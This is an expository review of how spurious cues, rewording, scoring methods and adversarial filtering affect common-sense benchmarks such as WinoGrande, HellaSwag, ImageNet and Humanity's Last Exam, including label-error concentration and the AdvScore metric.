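The written reasoning of newer models provides more evidence about how they choose answers. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* tests 12 models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. When the models saw only the answer options, reasoning before answering improved their accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. The researchers read 180 written explanations for ARC, half for correct answers and half for wrong ones. Some used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected false options or guessed the missing question.

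On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the original question in 83% of cases, compared with only 9% when it chose the wrong answer. Superficial cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. These results are good evidence that accuracy from the options alone can reflect real skill. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a written explanation may not describe how the model chose, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

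The researchers suggest that benchmark builders use these explanations to find and repair faulty questions. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

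## Testing answers with twin sentences and paraphrases

Partial-input tests show whether part of a question gives away the answer. Testers can learn how a model handles whole questions by changing the wording and comparing its answers. The model should change its answer between twin sentences and keep it when a paraphrase preserves the meaning.

### Scoring both twins together

The group score, the share of pairs in which a model gets both twins right, also works for larger groups of related sentences. Elazar and colleagues define it as the model's lowest score on any sentence in the group:

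group score = min f(x) over all sentences x in the group,

where f(x) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A test's group score is the average over its groups. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues had already proposed this for Winograd pairs in 2020. Random guessing would give 12.5% on groups of three, half as much as on pairs.

The table compares RoBERTa's scores on WinoGrande's paired development questions, 71.49% singly and 58.45% by pair, with several simple patterns of error.

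| | Single accuracy | Both right (group score) | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 71.5% | 58.5% | 26.1% | 15.5% |
| Same accuracy, errors independent | 71.5% | 51.1% | 40.8% | 8.1% |
| Same accuracy, never both wrong | 71.5% | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Always the same answer to both twins | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Elazar and colleagues highlight RoBERTa's 13-point drop from single accuracy to group score. But any model that makes mistakes will have a lower group score, unless it gets both twins wrong whenever it gets one wrong. If RoBERTa's errors on the two twins had been independent, the drop would have been 20 points.

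A cue in the shared words would make a model give both twins the same answer. RoBERTa did this in 26% of pairs, fewer than the 41% expected from independent errors. In the other 74%, it changed its answer when the word changed, and both answers were right about four times out of five. The group score is therefore evidence that RoBERTa mostly responds to the changed word. The many pairs with two wrong answers suggest that it sometimes responds to the word in the wrong direction.

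Neither the twins nor the group score protects against a cue in the changed word. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give an example from WinoGrande's filtered questions. A doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the solver has to decide who had terrible nerves recently. "Nerves" is strongly associated with anxiety, so if a twin asked who had mood swings, a model could get full credit through word association. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present the group score only as a way to make success through cues less likely.

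### How AFLite separates twins

A group score requires both twins, and AFLite often removes one of them. The WinoGrande paper reports that a third of the filtered questions have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The development set supports the higher figure, since Elazar and colleagues could use only 568 of its 1,267 questions, leaving out 55%.

AFLite kept about 26% of the questions it scored. If it had chosen them at random, about 74% of the surviving questions would have lost their twin. The actual figure was 56%, so AFLite tended to keep or delete twins together, presumably because their embeddings are similar.

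A test doesn't always need both twin sentences. The designers of the original Winograd challenge planned to use only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Kocijan and colleagues explain that a program relying on a cue in the shared words then has exactly a 50% chance of being right.

When the words that two twins share lead AFLite's classifiers to predict the same option for both, the classifiers get one twin right and the other wrong. AFLite tends to delete the one they get right, which leaves a sentence where the shared words point to the wrong answer. If this happens in many pairs, a model could learn to predict the opposite of what those words suggest, unless a later pass removes the remaining sentences too.

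RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole development set and 71.49% on the paired questions. These figures imply that it got about 84% of the 699 unpaired questions right. The 12-point difference between the paired and unpaired questions is too large to be due to chance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the unpaired questions are easier and may contain spurious cues.

The difference could also arise without cues. AFLite keeps both twins only if it finds neither predictable from RoBERTa's embeddings, so intact pairs should be especially hard for RoBERTa. When AFLite deletes one twin as predictable, RoBERTa may represent the situation well enough to answer the other twin too. A tester could check this by restoring the deleted twins and computing the group score on the restored pairs. A cue in the shared words can't produce correct answers to both twins, so a high group score would count against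 such a cue as the explanation.

The missing twins also make published scores hard to compare. RoBERTa scores 78.3% on the full development set, but its group score is 58.45%. Of that gap of about 20 points, 7 come from leaving out the unpaired questions and only 13 from scoring twins together. A benchmark builder who wants to use the group score could make the filter evaluate and delete twins as pairs.

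### Swapping names and changing tense

In 2018, before WinoGrande existed, Trichelair and colleagues reworded Winograd schemas by swapping the two candidates wherever the sentence still made sense. The same test can be applied to a WinoGrande question in which Robert wakes up at nine, Samuel wakes up at six, and the solver must choose who has less time to get ready. After the names are swapped, a solver that understands the sentence changes its answer from Robert to Samuel, while a solver that prefers one name gives the same answer both times.

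Abdou and colleagues altered sentences in ways that mostly keep the answer the same, such as switching the tense, changing the characters' gender or replacing a candidate with a synonym. Models scored lower after these changes, as they had when Trichelair and colleagues swapped the candidates.

A model may do worse on a reworded question for three reasons. It may have relied on a cue that the new wording removed, the new question may be harder or have a different meaning, or the scoring method may treat the two versions differently. Swapping names makes the last two unlikely, because the words are the same, people should find both versions equally easy, and the tester can score both in the same way. If a model does worse after the swap, it was probably using something irrelevant, such as a name or its position. A drop after replacing words with synonyms is weaker evidence of this, because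 the new word may be rarer or fit the sentence less well.

However, consistent answers don't show that a model has common sense. Kocijan and colleagues describe a 2018 system by Ali Emami and others that used hand-written rules and web searches. Swapping the candidates didn't hurt its performance, but it scored only 57.1% on the original schemas, where guessing would give 50%. Testers therefore need to report accuracy alongside consistency.

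In 2024, Kaiqiao Han and colleagues changed the candidates in Winograd schemas so that word association favoured the wrong answer, and models' accuracy fell. The cause of a drop is easier to identify in such a test than after general rewording, because the experimenters chose which cue to reverse.

### WinoGrande with the blank at the end

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande's development set so that the blank comes last. For example, "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the _ is too large" could become "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because of the excessive size of the _". They had five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reword each question, then chose the best version by hand and corrected it for 433 questions. They dropped 82 questions that broke the rules for Winograd schemas, for instance because word association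 gave away the answer.

They tested open models released between 2022 and 2024. The table shows the range of scores within each family. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Model family | Size in parameters | Original wording | Rewritten | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 | 7 to 65 billion | 70–77% | 58–67% | 10–12 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7 to 70 billion | 69–78% | 58–70% | 8–11 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 to 27 billion | 66–74% | 56–68% | 6–10 |
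| OPT | 1.3 to 66 billion | 60–69% | 53–58% | 7–12 |
| Pythia | 1 to 12 billion | 54–63% | 52–53% | 1–11 |

All 18 models scored lower on the rewritten questions. Gevers and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that models answer WinoGrande questions by reasoning, and suggest that the models rely on spurious cues, memorised text or both. They add that AFLite may no longer be effective against large language models.

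The drop in points is a poor measure of how much a model relies on cues. The smallest Pythia lost only one point, but it started only four points above chance. The largest Pythia lost 11 of its 13 points above chance, while the largest LLaMA 2 lost 8 of its 28.

The scoring method is a serious problem for the comparison, because it changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, the researchers put each option in the blank and computed

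log P(words after the blank | words before it, including the option).

In the trophy example, this compares how likely "is too large" is after "trophy" and after "suitcase". No words follow the blank in the rewritten sentences, so they computed

log P(option | words before it).

The new method compares the probabilities of the words "trophy" and "suitcase". If a model assigns "suitcase" ten times the probability of "trophy" regardless of what the sentence means, it will choose the suitcase on the rewritten version unless the meaning favours the trophy by more than ten to one. The original method avoids this problem because it scores the same words, "is too large", after both options. The new method also tends to favour options with fewer tokens, because each additional token lowers the total.

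Gevers and colleagues prefer the new method because, they argue, it tests directly which option the model would choose from the context, while the old one measures how naturally the rest of the sentence follows. They acknowledge that the change of method could explain the drop. If so, part of the drop may reflect only a model's bias toward common words, which is unrelated to cues in WinoGrande. Scoring complete pairs of rewritten twins would help to measure this bias, because the bias makes a model choose the same option for both twins.

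The rewritten questions may also be harder. Three annotators checked 100 of them, and all three accepted 85, but they judged only whether the sentence was grammatical and whether the blank came last. They did not check whether the meaning was unchanged or whether people still find the answer easily. The phrase "because of the excessive size of the _" is also more awkward to complete than one using "is too large".

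Gevers and colleagues also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they require, such as physical, social or spatial, and report that accuracy was lower on the reworded questions in every category. There were exceptions for individual models, such as the smallest OPT model, which improved from 56% to 61% on spatial questions and from 50% to 55% on questions about time. The general drop doesn't identify the cause, since a new scoring method and the loss of many different cues would both affect every category.

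The result for the largest Gemma 2 is doubtful for another reason. The model scored 66% on the original questions, below both smaller versions and below the 83.7% that Google reports for it on WinoGrande. Gevers and colleagues got close to the published scores for LLaMA 2, so something specific to this Gemma model or its setup probably lowered its score.

### Whether the models had memorised WinoGrande

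A model that has memorised a question's exact wording might fail when the wording changes. Gevers and colleagues therefore searched for WinoGrande's development questions in the training data of the two model families whose data they could obtain. They found none in the Pile, Pythia's training data. In RedPajama, which they treated as LLaMA 1's training data, they found 22 questions (1.7%), each of which appeared once, in an academic paper.

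LLaMA 1 did not score significantly higher on these 22 questions than on the rest. With so few questions, the test could easily miss a real effect, and the result for one of the four model sizes was close to significance (p = 0.054). However, memorising these questions can't explain much of the drop. Even if memorisation accounted for every correct answer to them, it would add at most 1.7 points to the score, and the LLaMA 1 models lost between 10 and 12. Pythia is even clearer evidence that memorisation isn't the main cause, because three of its four versions lost 8 points or more although none of the questions appear in the Pile, its training data.

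For models with undisclosed training data, the researchers compared 100 questions from the original Winograd schemas with 100 from WinoGrande's test set. Many of the Winograd schemas have appeared online, and RedPajama contains 58.2% of them and the Pile about 30%. The answers to WinoGrande's test set are not public, so the researchers labelled those questions themselves. They rewrote both samples in the same way as the development set.

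Averaged over all 18 models, the rewording lowered accuracy by about 24 points on the Winograd schemas, 9 on the WinoGrande test questions and 9 on the development questions. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the drop on the development set, because the drop was nearly the same on the test set, whose answers models are much less likely to have seen. The larger drop on the Winograd schemas fits the idea that models had memorised them, but partial-input tests by Elazar and colleagues suggested that the schemas also contain more spurious cues, and rewording could remove both advantages.

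The search looked for complete questions, so it would miss reworded ones. Gevers and colleagues also point out that developers may have used benchmark questions in later stages of training, which a search of the pretraining text cannot reveal.

### HellaSwag in seven other forms

*HellaSwag-Pro* makes larger changes and includes a human baseline. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) took 1,600 questions from HellaSwag and a Chinese counterpart they had built, and made seven variants of each, 11,200 in total. For the Chinese questions, they used a form of adversarial filtering in which one language model rewrote wrong endings until they fooled several other models, while people discarded those that were too hard for humans.

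In one original question, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole. The right ending is "stands and lifts the weight over her head". The variants change the question as follows.

| Variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| Problem restatement | The context and the right ending use different words, and the wrong endings stay the same |
| Reverse conversion | The solver reads that she lifts the weight and picks what happened before |
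| Causal inference | The solver picks the reason for her actions |
| Sentence ordering | The solver puts the sentences in the right order |
| Scenario refinement | She changes her mind, so an ending that was wrong becomes right |
| Negative transformation | The solver picks what she will not do |
| Critical testing | She postpones her workout, so no ending fits, and the right answer is a new option that rejects the other four |

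The table shows average accuracy on the original questions and the variants in both languages.

| Solver | Original questions | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 71.4% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 69.1% | 45.0% |

People did about equally well on both, which suggests that the variants aren't harder for them in general. But annotators had discarded more than half of the 24,260 variants that a language model generated, which probably raised the human score on the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that models don't truly understand the common-sense knowledge involved.

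The problem restatement, causal inference and sentence ordering variants caused few difficulties. Negative transformation and scenario refinement accounted for more than half of the drop in almost all models, and accuracy on negative transformation averaged only 9.01%.

Restatement is the closest of the seven to WinoWhat's rewording, and here both versions are scored the same way. Its small effect suggests that rewording alone doesn't necessarily lower a model's score. But restatement doesn't change the wrong endings, so it keeps HellaSwag's main cue, the clumsy style of its machine-written endings. In the barbell question, a model can reject the wrong ending "swings and lands in her arms" however the context is worded, so a stable score doesn't rule out that the model relies on cues.

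Negative transformation makes that cue favour the wrong answers. The context now ends with "The lady will not", and the right answer is "swings and lands in her arms", because it is the least plausible action. For the open models, Li and colleagues counted the option with the highest length-adjusted log-probability as the model's answer. Text about a weightlifter might well say that she will not lift the weight, but hardly anyone would write that she will not swing and land in her arms. A model that understands "not" can therefore still give the right answer a low probability. A score of 9%, where guessing would give 25%, shows a consistent preference for plausible text but is only weak evidence that models don't understand negation.

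In the published example of scenario refinement, the lady decides not to lift the barbell, but the answer marked correct is still that she "swings and lands in her arms". The option that she "pulls the barbell forward" makes more sense but is marked wrong. If many variants are like this one, some of the drop comes from faulty answer keys. People's high average score suggests that most variants are sound, but that average could hide a weak category among the seven.

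Li and colleagues also report how often models answer both an original question and its variant correctly, which they take to reflect genuine understanding. GPT-4o did so in 69.3% of cases, but its separate accuracies of 90.0% and 76.1% would give 68.5% even if the two results were independent. Like the group score, the joint figure is informative only when compared with the rate expected from independent errors.

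The evaluation method also had a large effect. With log-probability scoring, the open models averaged about 45% on the variants. When Li and colleagues added three worked examples and an instruction to reason in English before answering, the average rose to about 65%. The same instruction without examples lowered it to about 38%, perhaps because some models didn't give their answer in the required form. This 27-point range equals the largest gap between original questions and variants for any model tested. The simplest method evidently missed some of the models' knowledge, so a low score on a variant can reflect an unfamiliar format as well as a lack of common sense.

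## Label errors, model rankings and ageing in filtered benchmarks

A filter that keeps the questions a model gets wrong also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the filter treats the question as hard.

Suppose a hypothetical dataset has 10,000 questions, 3% of them mislabelled. The adversary's answer disagrees with the label on 8% of the correctly labelled questions and 95% of the mislabelled ones, and the filter keeps the questions where they disagree.

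| | Before filtering | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 9,700 | 776 |
| Mislabelled questions | 300 | 285 |
| Share mislabelled | 3% | 27% |

A solver with perfect judgement would score only 73% on the filtered test, and a better adversary would lower that score. If the adversary missed only 2% of the sound questions, 194 of them would remain, and about 60% of the test would be mislabelled.

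In general, the share of wrong labels after filtering is

θ = πc / f,

where π is their share before filtering, c is the fraction of the mislabelled questions that the filter keeps, and f is the fraction of all questions that it keeps. Here, that is 0.03 × 0.95 / 0.1061 ≈ 0.27. Errors become more concentrated whenever c is larger than f.

### Measurements on images

The formula comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?*, in which Guo (2026) measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. People had already relabelled these photographs twice for other researchers, so Guo could apply a filter and count the wrong labels among the images it kept.

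| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one classifier gets wrong | about 25% | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

These figures imply that the strictest filter kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled images and 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. The exact figures depend on which relabelling is treated as correct. The two differ on 14% of the images, and using the second raises the 61% figure to 69%.

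Another 26% of the images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were the kind that the builder of a hard test wants, showing a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers recognised.

The effect also appears in VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs in which ten people answered each question. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the annotators gave it. About 19% of official answers are disputed overall, compared with 66% for the questions that six models all failed. A disputed answer may still be correct, so the higher rate is evidence of ambiguity as much as of error.

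The invented adversary's 95% is high compared with a typical ImageNet classifier, which missed only about half of the wrongly labelled images, presumably because it had learned from labels with similar mistakes. AFLite's classifiers also train on the dataset's own labels, so they may learn mistakes that annotators make consistently, and AFLite will then delete those examples. Isolated mistakes are more likely to survive. AFLite also keeps every example with a predictability score below 0.75, a much looser rule than requiring 66 classifiers to fail, so it should concentrate errors less than Guo's strictest filter.

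### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 questions from subject experts in dozens of fields. According to Scale AI, which helped build it, candidate questions were tested on leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. Human experts then reviewed about 13,000 questions.

AFLite removes questions that a classifier can predict after training on other questions from the same dataset. The models that screened the exam had no such training, so the screening removed questions they could already answer, whether from knowledge or from a cue. A question with a strong cue could pass if the models had not learned that cue. A question with a wrong answer key is also more likely to pass, because a model that must write a short answer will rarely produce the same wrong answer by chance.

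FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's builders later had experts check a health-focused subset and reported that the experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's.

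Ríos attributes the errors to the exam's method of selecting questions. That is plausible, but the audits cover only questions that passed the screening, so they cannot show how much the screening raised the error rate. Hurried checking is another likely cause. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify it fully.

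In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. They checked problem statements and reference solutions as well as answers, and recorded faults as small as notation errors, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

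Some of that gain may be circular. Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to find suspect questions and suggest repairs, which could have shifted some of the benchmark's answers toward those that models tend to produce. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk.

### How the adversary changes model rankings

Even with perfect labels, a filtered test may favour some models over others. Phang and colleagues studied this with 18 pretrained language models, which served both as adversaries and as the models under test. They included versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, BART and DeBERTa, and ranged from 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers filtered the validation sets of SNLI, MNLI, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA as follows:

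1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data, 10% for the two inference datasets and 5,000 examples for the other two.
2. Use it to compute embeddings of the remaining training examples and of the validation examples.
3. Run AFLite on the training examples, with 64 classifiers per pass.
4. In each pass, have the same classifiers answer the validation examples, and delete every validation example with a predictability score of at least 0.75.
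5. Test all 18 models, each fine-tuned separately on the full training set, on the validation examples that remain.

The classifiers never train on validation examples, so those examples cannot influence the filter. The researchers averaged their results over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs.

Filtering with stronger adversary models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the largest DeBERTa v3, where guessing would give about 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed well above chance.

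On three of the datasets, however, the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary got stronger. One explanation from Phang and colleagues is that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. Filtering with a weak adversary removes the examples on which the shortcuts work and leaves those on which they fail, so weak models do worse than chance. A strong adversary also answers many of the remaining examples correctly, so the filter removes those too.

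The models' ranking depended on which adversary filtered the data, especially on SNLI and MNLI. A model usually fell several places when the filter used that model's pretrained network, and it never rose. The only models that did not fall were already at or near the bottom of the ranking.

Much of the remaining instability in the rankings could be noise. With strong adversaries, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI, so neighbouring models were on average 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 examples remained after filtering, chance alone would move each score by about 1.5 points. Noise is a weaker explanation for why models fell when their own network was used for filtering, because it would have raised some of them.

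Phang and colleagues also compared how well human annotators agreed on the examples each filter kept. Five people had labelled every validation example in SNLI and MNLI. With the strongest adversary, average agreement with the official label fell from 88.1% to 73.2% on SNLI and from 88.5% to 73.2% on MNLI. Agreement can't fall below 60%, because an example needed three of its five labels to match to enter the dataset. For examples deleted in the first pass, agreement was about 90% whichever model was the adversary. The drop in agreement on the kept examples fits the fall in human accuracy that Le Bras and colleagues found on filtered SNLI.

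Low agreement among annotators doesn't always mean a label is wrong. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) gives the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. If a test accepts only one label for such examples, it marks a reasonable answer wrong, and comparisons between models then depend heavily on these examples.

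Phang and colleagues found a similar penalty in Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool RoBERTa in the second and third rounds. RoBERTa scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at chance. Almost all the comparisons involve encoder models like BERT, and none involves a large generative model like GPT-3, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown.

### Whether a filtered test can measure progress

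Bowman and Dahl argue that finding examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. A filter can remove every example of a skill that the adversary model has mastered, even though the task requires that skill. A later model that has lost the skill would then not score any lower.

They also warn that such a test rewards models for differing from the adversary, even if they are no better. Suppose the adversary gets 10% of all questions wrong and the builder keeps only those. The adversary scores 0% on the test, while another model with the same error rate but unrelated errors scores 90%. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the adversary's training data so that the new model makes different mistakes.

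In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests mean nothing. Someone could build a test using only questions that a particular person gets wrong, and that person would score zero, however competent. He still thinks adversarial collection is promising for training data and for studying how models behave.

His argument applies fully only to tests made up entirely of questions a model got wrong. AFLite's rule is looser and does not force RoBERTa's score on WinoGrande to zero. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after full training. But WinoGrande scores depend partly on which network supplied the embeddings.

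The case for adversarial tests starts with saturation. Like HellaSwag's builders, Meta AI (2020) argued that benchmarks should change as models improve, using the best current models to build them. Bowman and Dahl agree that saturation is serious. When researchers collected tasks for SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests, they had to exclude most submissions because BERT already matched a majority vote of crowd workers on them. Models soon saturated the eight tasks that remained.

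A saturated test needs many more questions to detect an improvement. A few thousand are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. A simpler estimate, which treats the two models' errors as independent, gives a factor of about 12, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. Bowman and Dahl calculate that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

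Benchmark builders need harder questions, but filtering doesn't necessarily help them compare strong models. In these experiments, the strongest filters pushed all the models' scores on MNLI, which was close to saturation, into the same narrow range just above chance. Stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but those datasets needed filtering less because models had more room to improve on them.

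Bowman and Dahl would rather have experts guide the crowd workers and have several people check each label. Bowman adds that pretrained models no longer need a large training set with every benchmark, so builders can focus on a small, careful test. This approach is slower. Adversarial methods can still help builders find out which skills to test.

### Several adversaries

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different adversaries, or weighting examples by the results from each, to spread the penalty. They did not test either idea. They expect both to take much more computing time and neither to solve the problem of low agreement, since every adversary they tried selected contested examples.

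How a builder combines the adversaries also matters. In Guo's results, keeping only the examples that every adversary misses raised the share of wrong labels from 28% with one classifier to 61% with 66. Averaging the predictability scores would be milder, because an example that only some adversaries predict easily would get a middling score, and no single model would determine whether it stays.

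### Human checks after filtering

Checking labels after filtering is efficient because fewer examples remain and the errors are concentrated among them. Guo tested this on 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified. Another 36 models scored 22% on them, and about half of their errors were on wrongly labelled images. Both relabellings agreed that 444 of the photographs showed only the labelled object. The models scored 44% on these, so the test was still hard without the bad labels. Keeping only these photographs made the test much smaller, partly because the rule also excluded correctly labelled photographs with several objects.

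Published benchmarks give mixed evidence on how well human checks prevent label errors. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong, from which people selected clear pictures of single objects. One person relabelled a small sample for Guo without seeing any model's answers. Sixty images were unclear, and 10% of the labels on the other 140 were judged wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. ImageNet-Hard also excludes 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet one relabelling found that 32% of its images from ImageNet still have no correct label.

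AI judges are a weak substitute for people for finding label errors. Guo had two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, check labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. They found 68% of the errors in ImageNet photographs that had passed a failure filter, but only 7% of the errors that the human annotator had found in ImageNet-A.

### AdvScore

A builder can also measure whether a test is still harder for models than for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a score for this called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together. The probability that a person or model with skill β answers a question correctly is

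p = σ(γ(β − θ)),

where θ is now the question's difficulty, γ measures how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled solvers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If skill equals difficulty, p is 50%.

The score for a question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

Here, μ is the probability that a typical skilled person answers correctly minus the same probability for a typical skilled model, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. The term δ measures how much the probabilities vary among the most skilled people, and it lowers the score of ambiguous questions. The bonus κ raises the score of questions that separate solvers well. It depends on the area under an information curve, which equals γ, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

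Sung and colleagues applied the score to four datasets of questions or claims meant to be hard for models, using 9,347 human responses and ten models. They built one of the datasets, AdvQA, with trivia writers who could see how models responded as they wrote.

| Dataset | μ | δ | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
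| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

A negative score means the skilled models did better than the skilled people. The researchers recalculated the scores as new models came out between 2020 and 2024. TrickMe's score was the highest at first and then fell sharply, while the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022.

AdvScore gives little credit to most mislabelled questions. If people and models both give the true answer but the answer key is wrong, both groups are marked wrong and μ is close to zero. The ambiguity term has less effect than its purpose suggests, lowering a score by about 10% at most when average values of δ are between 0.01 and 0.11.

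The method needs many human answers, preferably from experts, and Sung and colleagues did not apply it to WinoGrande or HellaSwag. The typical skilled model is an average of the stronger half of the pool, so a dataset can keep a positive score even after the best model outperforms people.

### WinoGrande and HellaSwag today

HellaSwag is still in wide use. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* lists Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, both from 2025, among the models whose developers report a HellaSwag score. In the paper's audit, two models read all four endings and wrote the number of their choice, and their scores differed from those based on log-probability.

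| Model | Highest log-probability | Written choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 84% | 92% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 87% | 86% |

OLMo leads by 3 points with the first method, and Qwen leads by 6 with the second. Differences between the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model may explain part of the change. A reader comparing scores from two developers' reports therefore needs to know that both used the same method and the same number of worked examples in the prompt.

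HellaSwag's faulty questions also limit the score a model can reach through good judgement alone. Gemini marked 1.1% of the validation questions as having the wrong answer labelled best and 8.0% as having several correct answers. If a model had to guess between two good endings on the 8%, perfect judgement would give about 95%, close to the human score of 95.6%. A model that scores well above this has probably memorised answers or learned to recognise human writing. The estimate is rough because it depends on Gemini's labels.

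Qwen's 92% is about 3 points below that limit. With 10,042 questions, a gap between two models near 92% has to be about 0.8 points before it is unlikely to be luck. HellaSwag can therefore still distinguish a few levels among strong models, but implausible wrong endings and differences in method could easily account for gaps of that size. The benchmark separates small models much better. In the same audit, eight models with one to two billion parameters scored between 41% and 70%.

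WinoGrande leaves more room for improvement, but its scores are even harder to compare. For example, the two scores reported for the largest Gemma 2 model are 66% and 83.7%.

The development set, which most testers use, also has only 1,267 questions. At around 84% accuracy, two models' scores have to differ by about 3 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if the models tend to miss the same questions. WinoGrande can therefore distinguish a weak model from a strong one when one team tests both in the same way, but it cannot reliably rank strong models that are a point or two apart.
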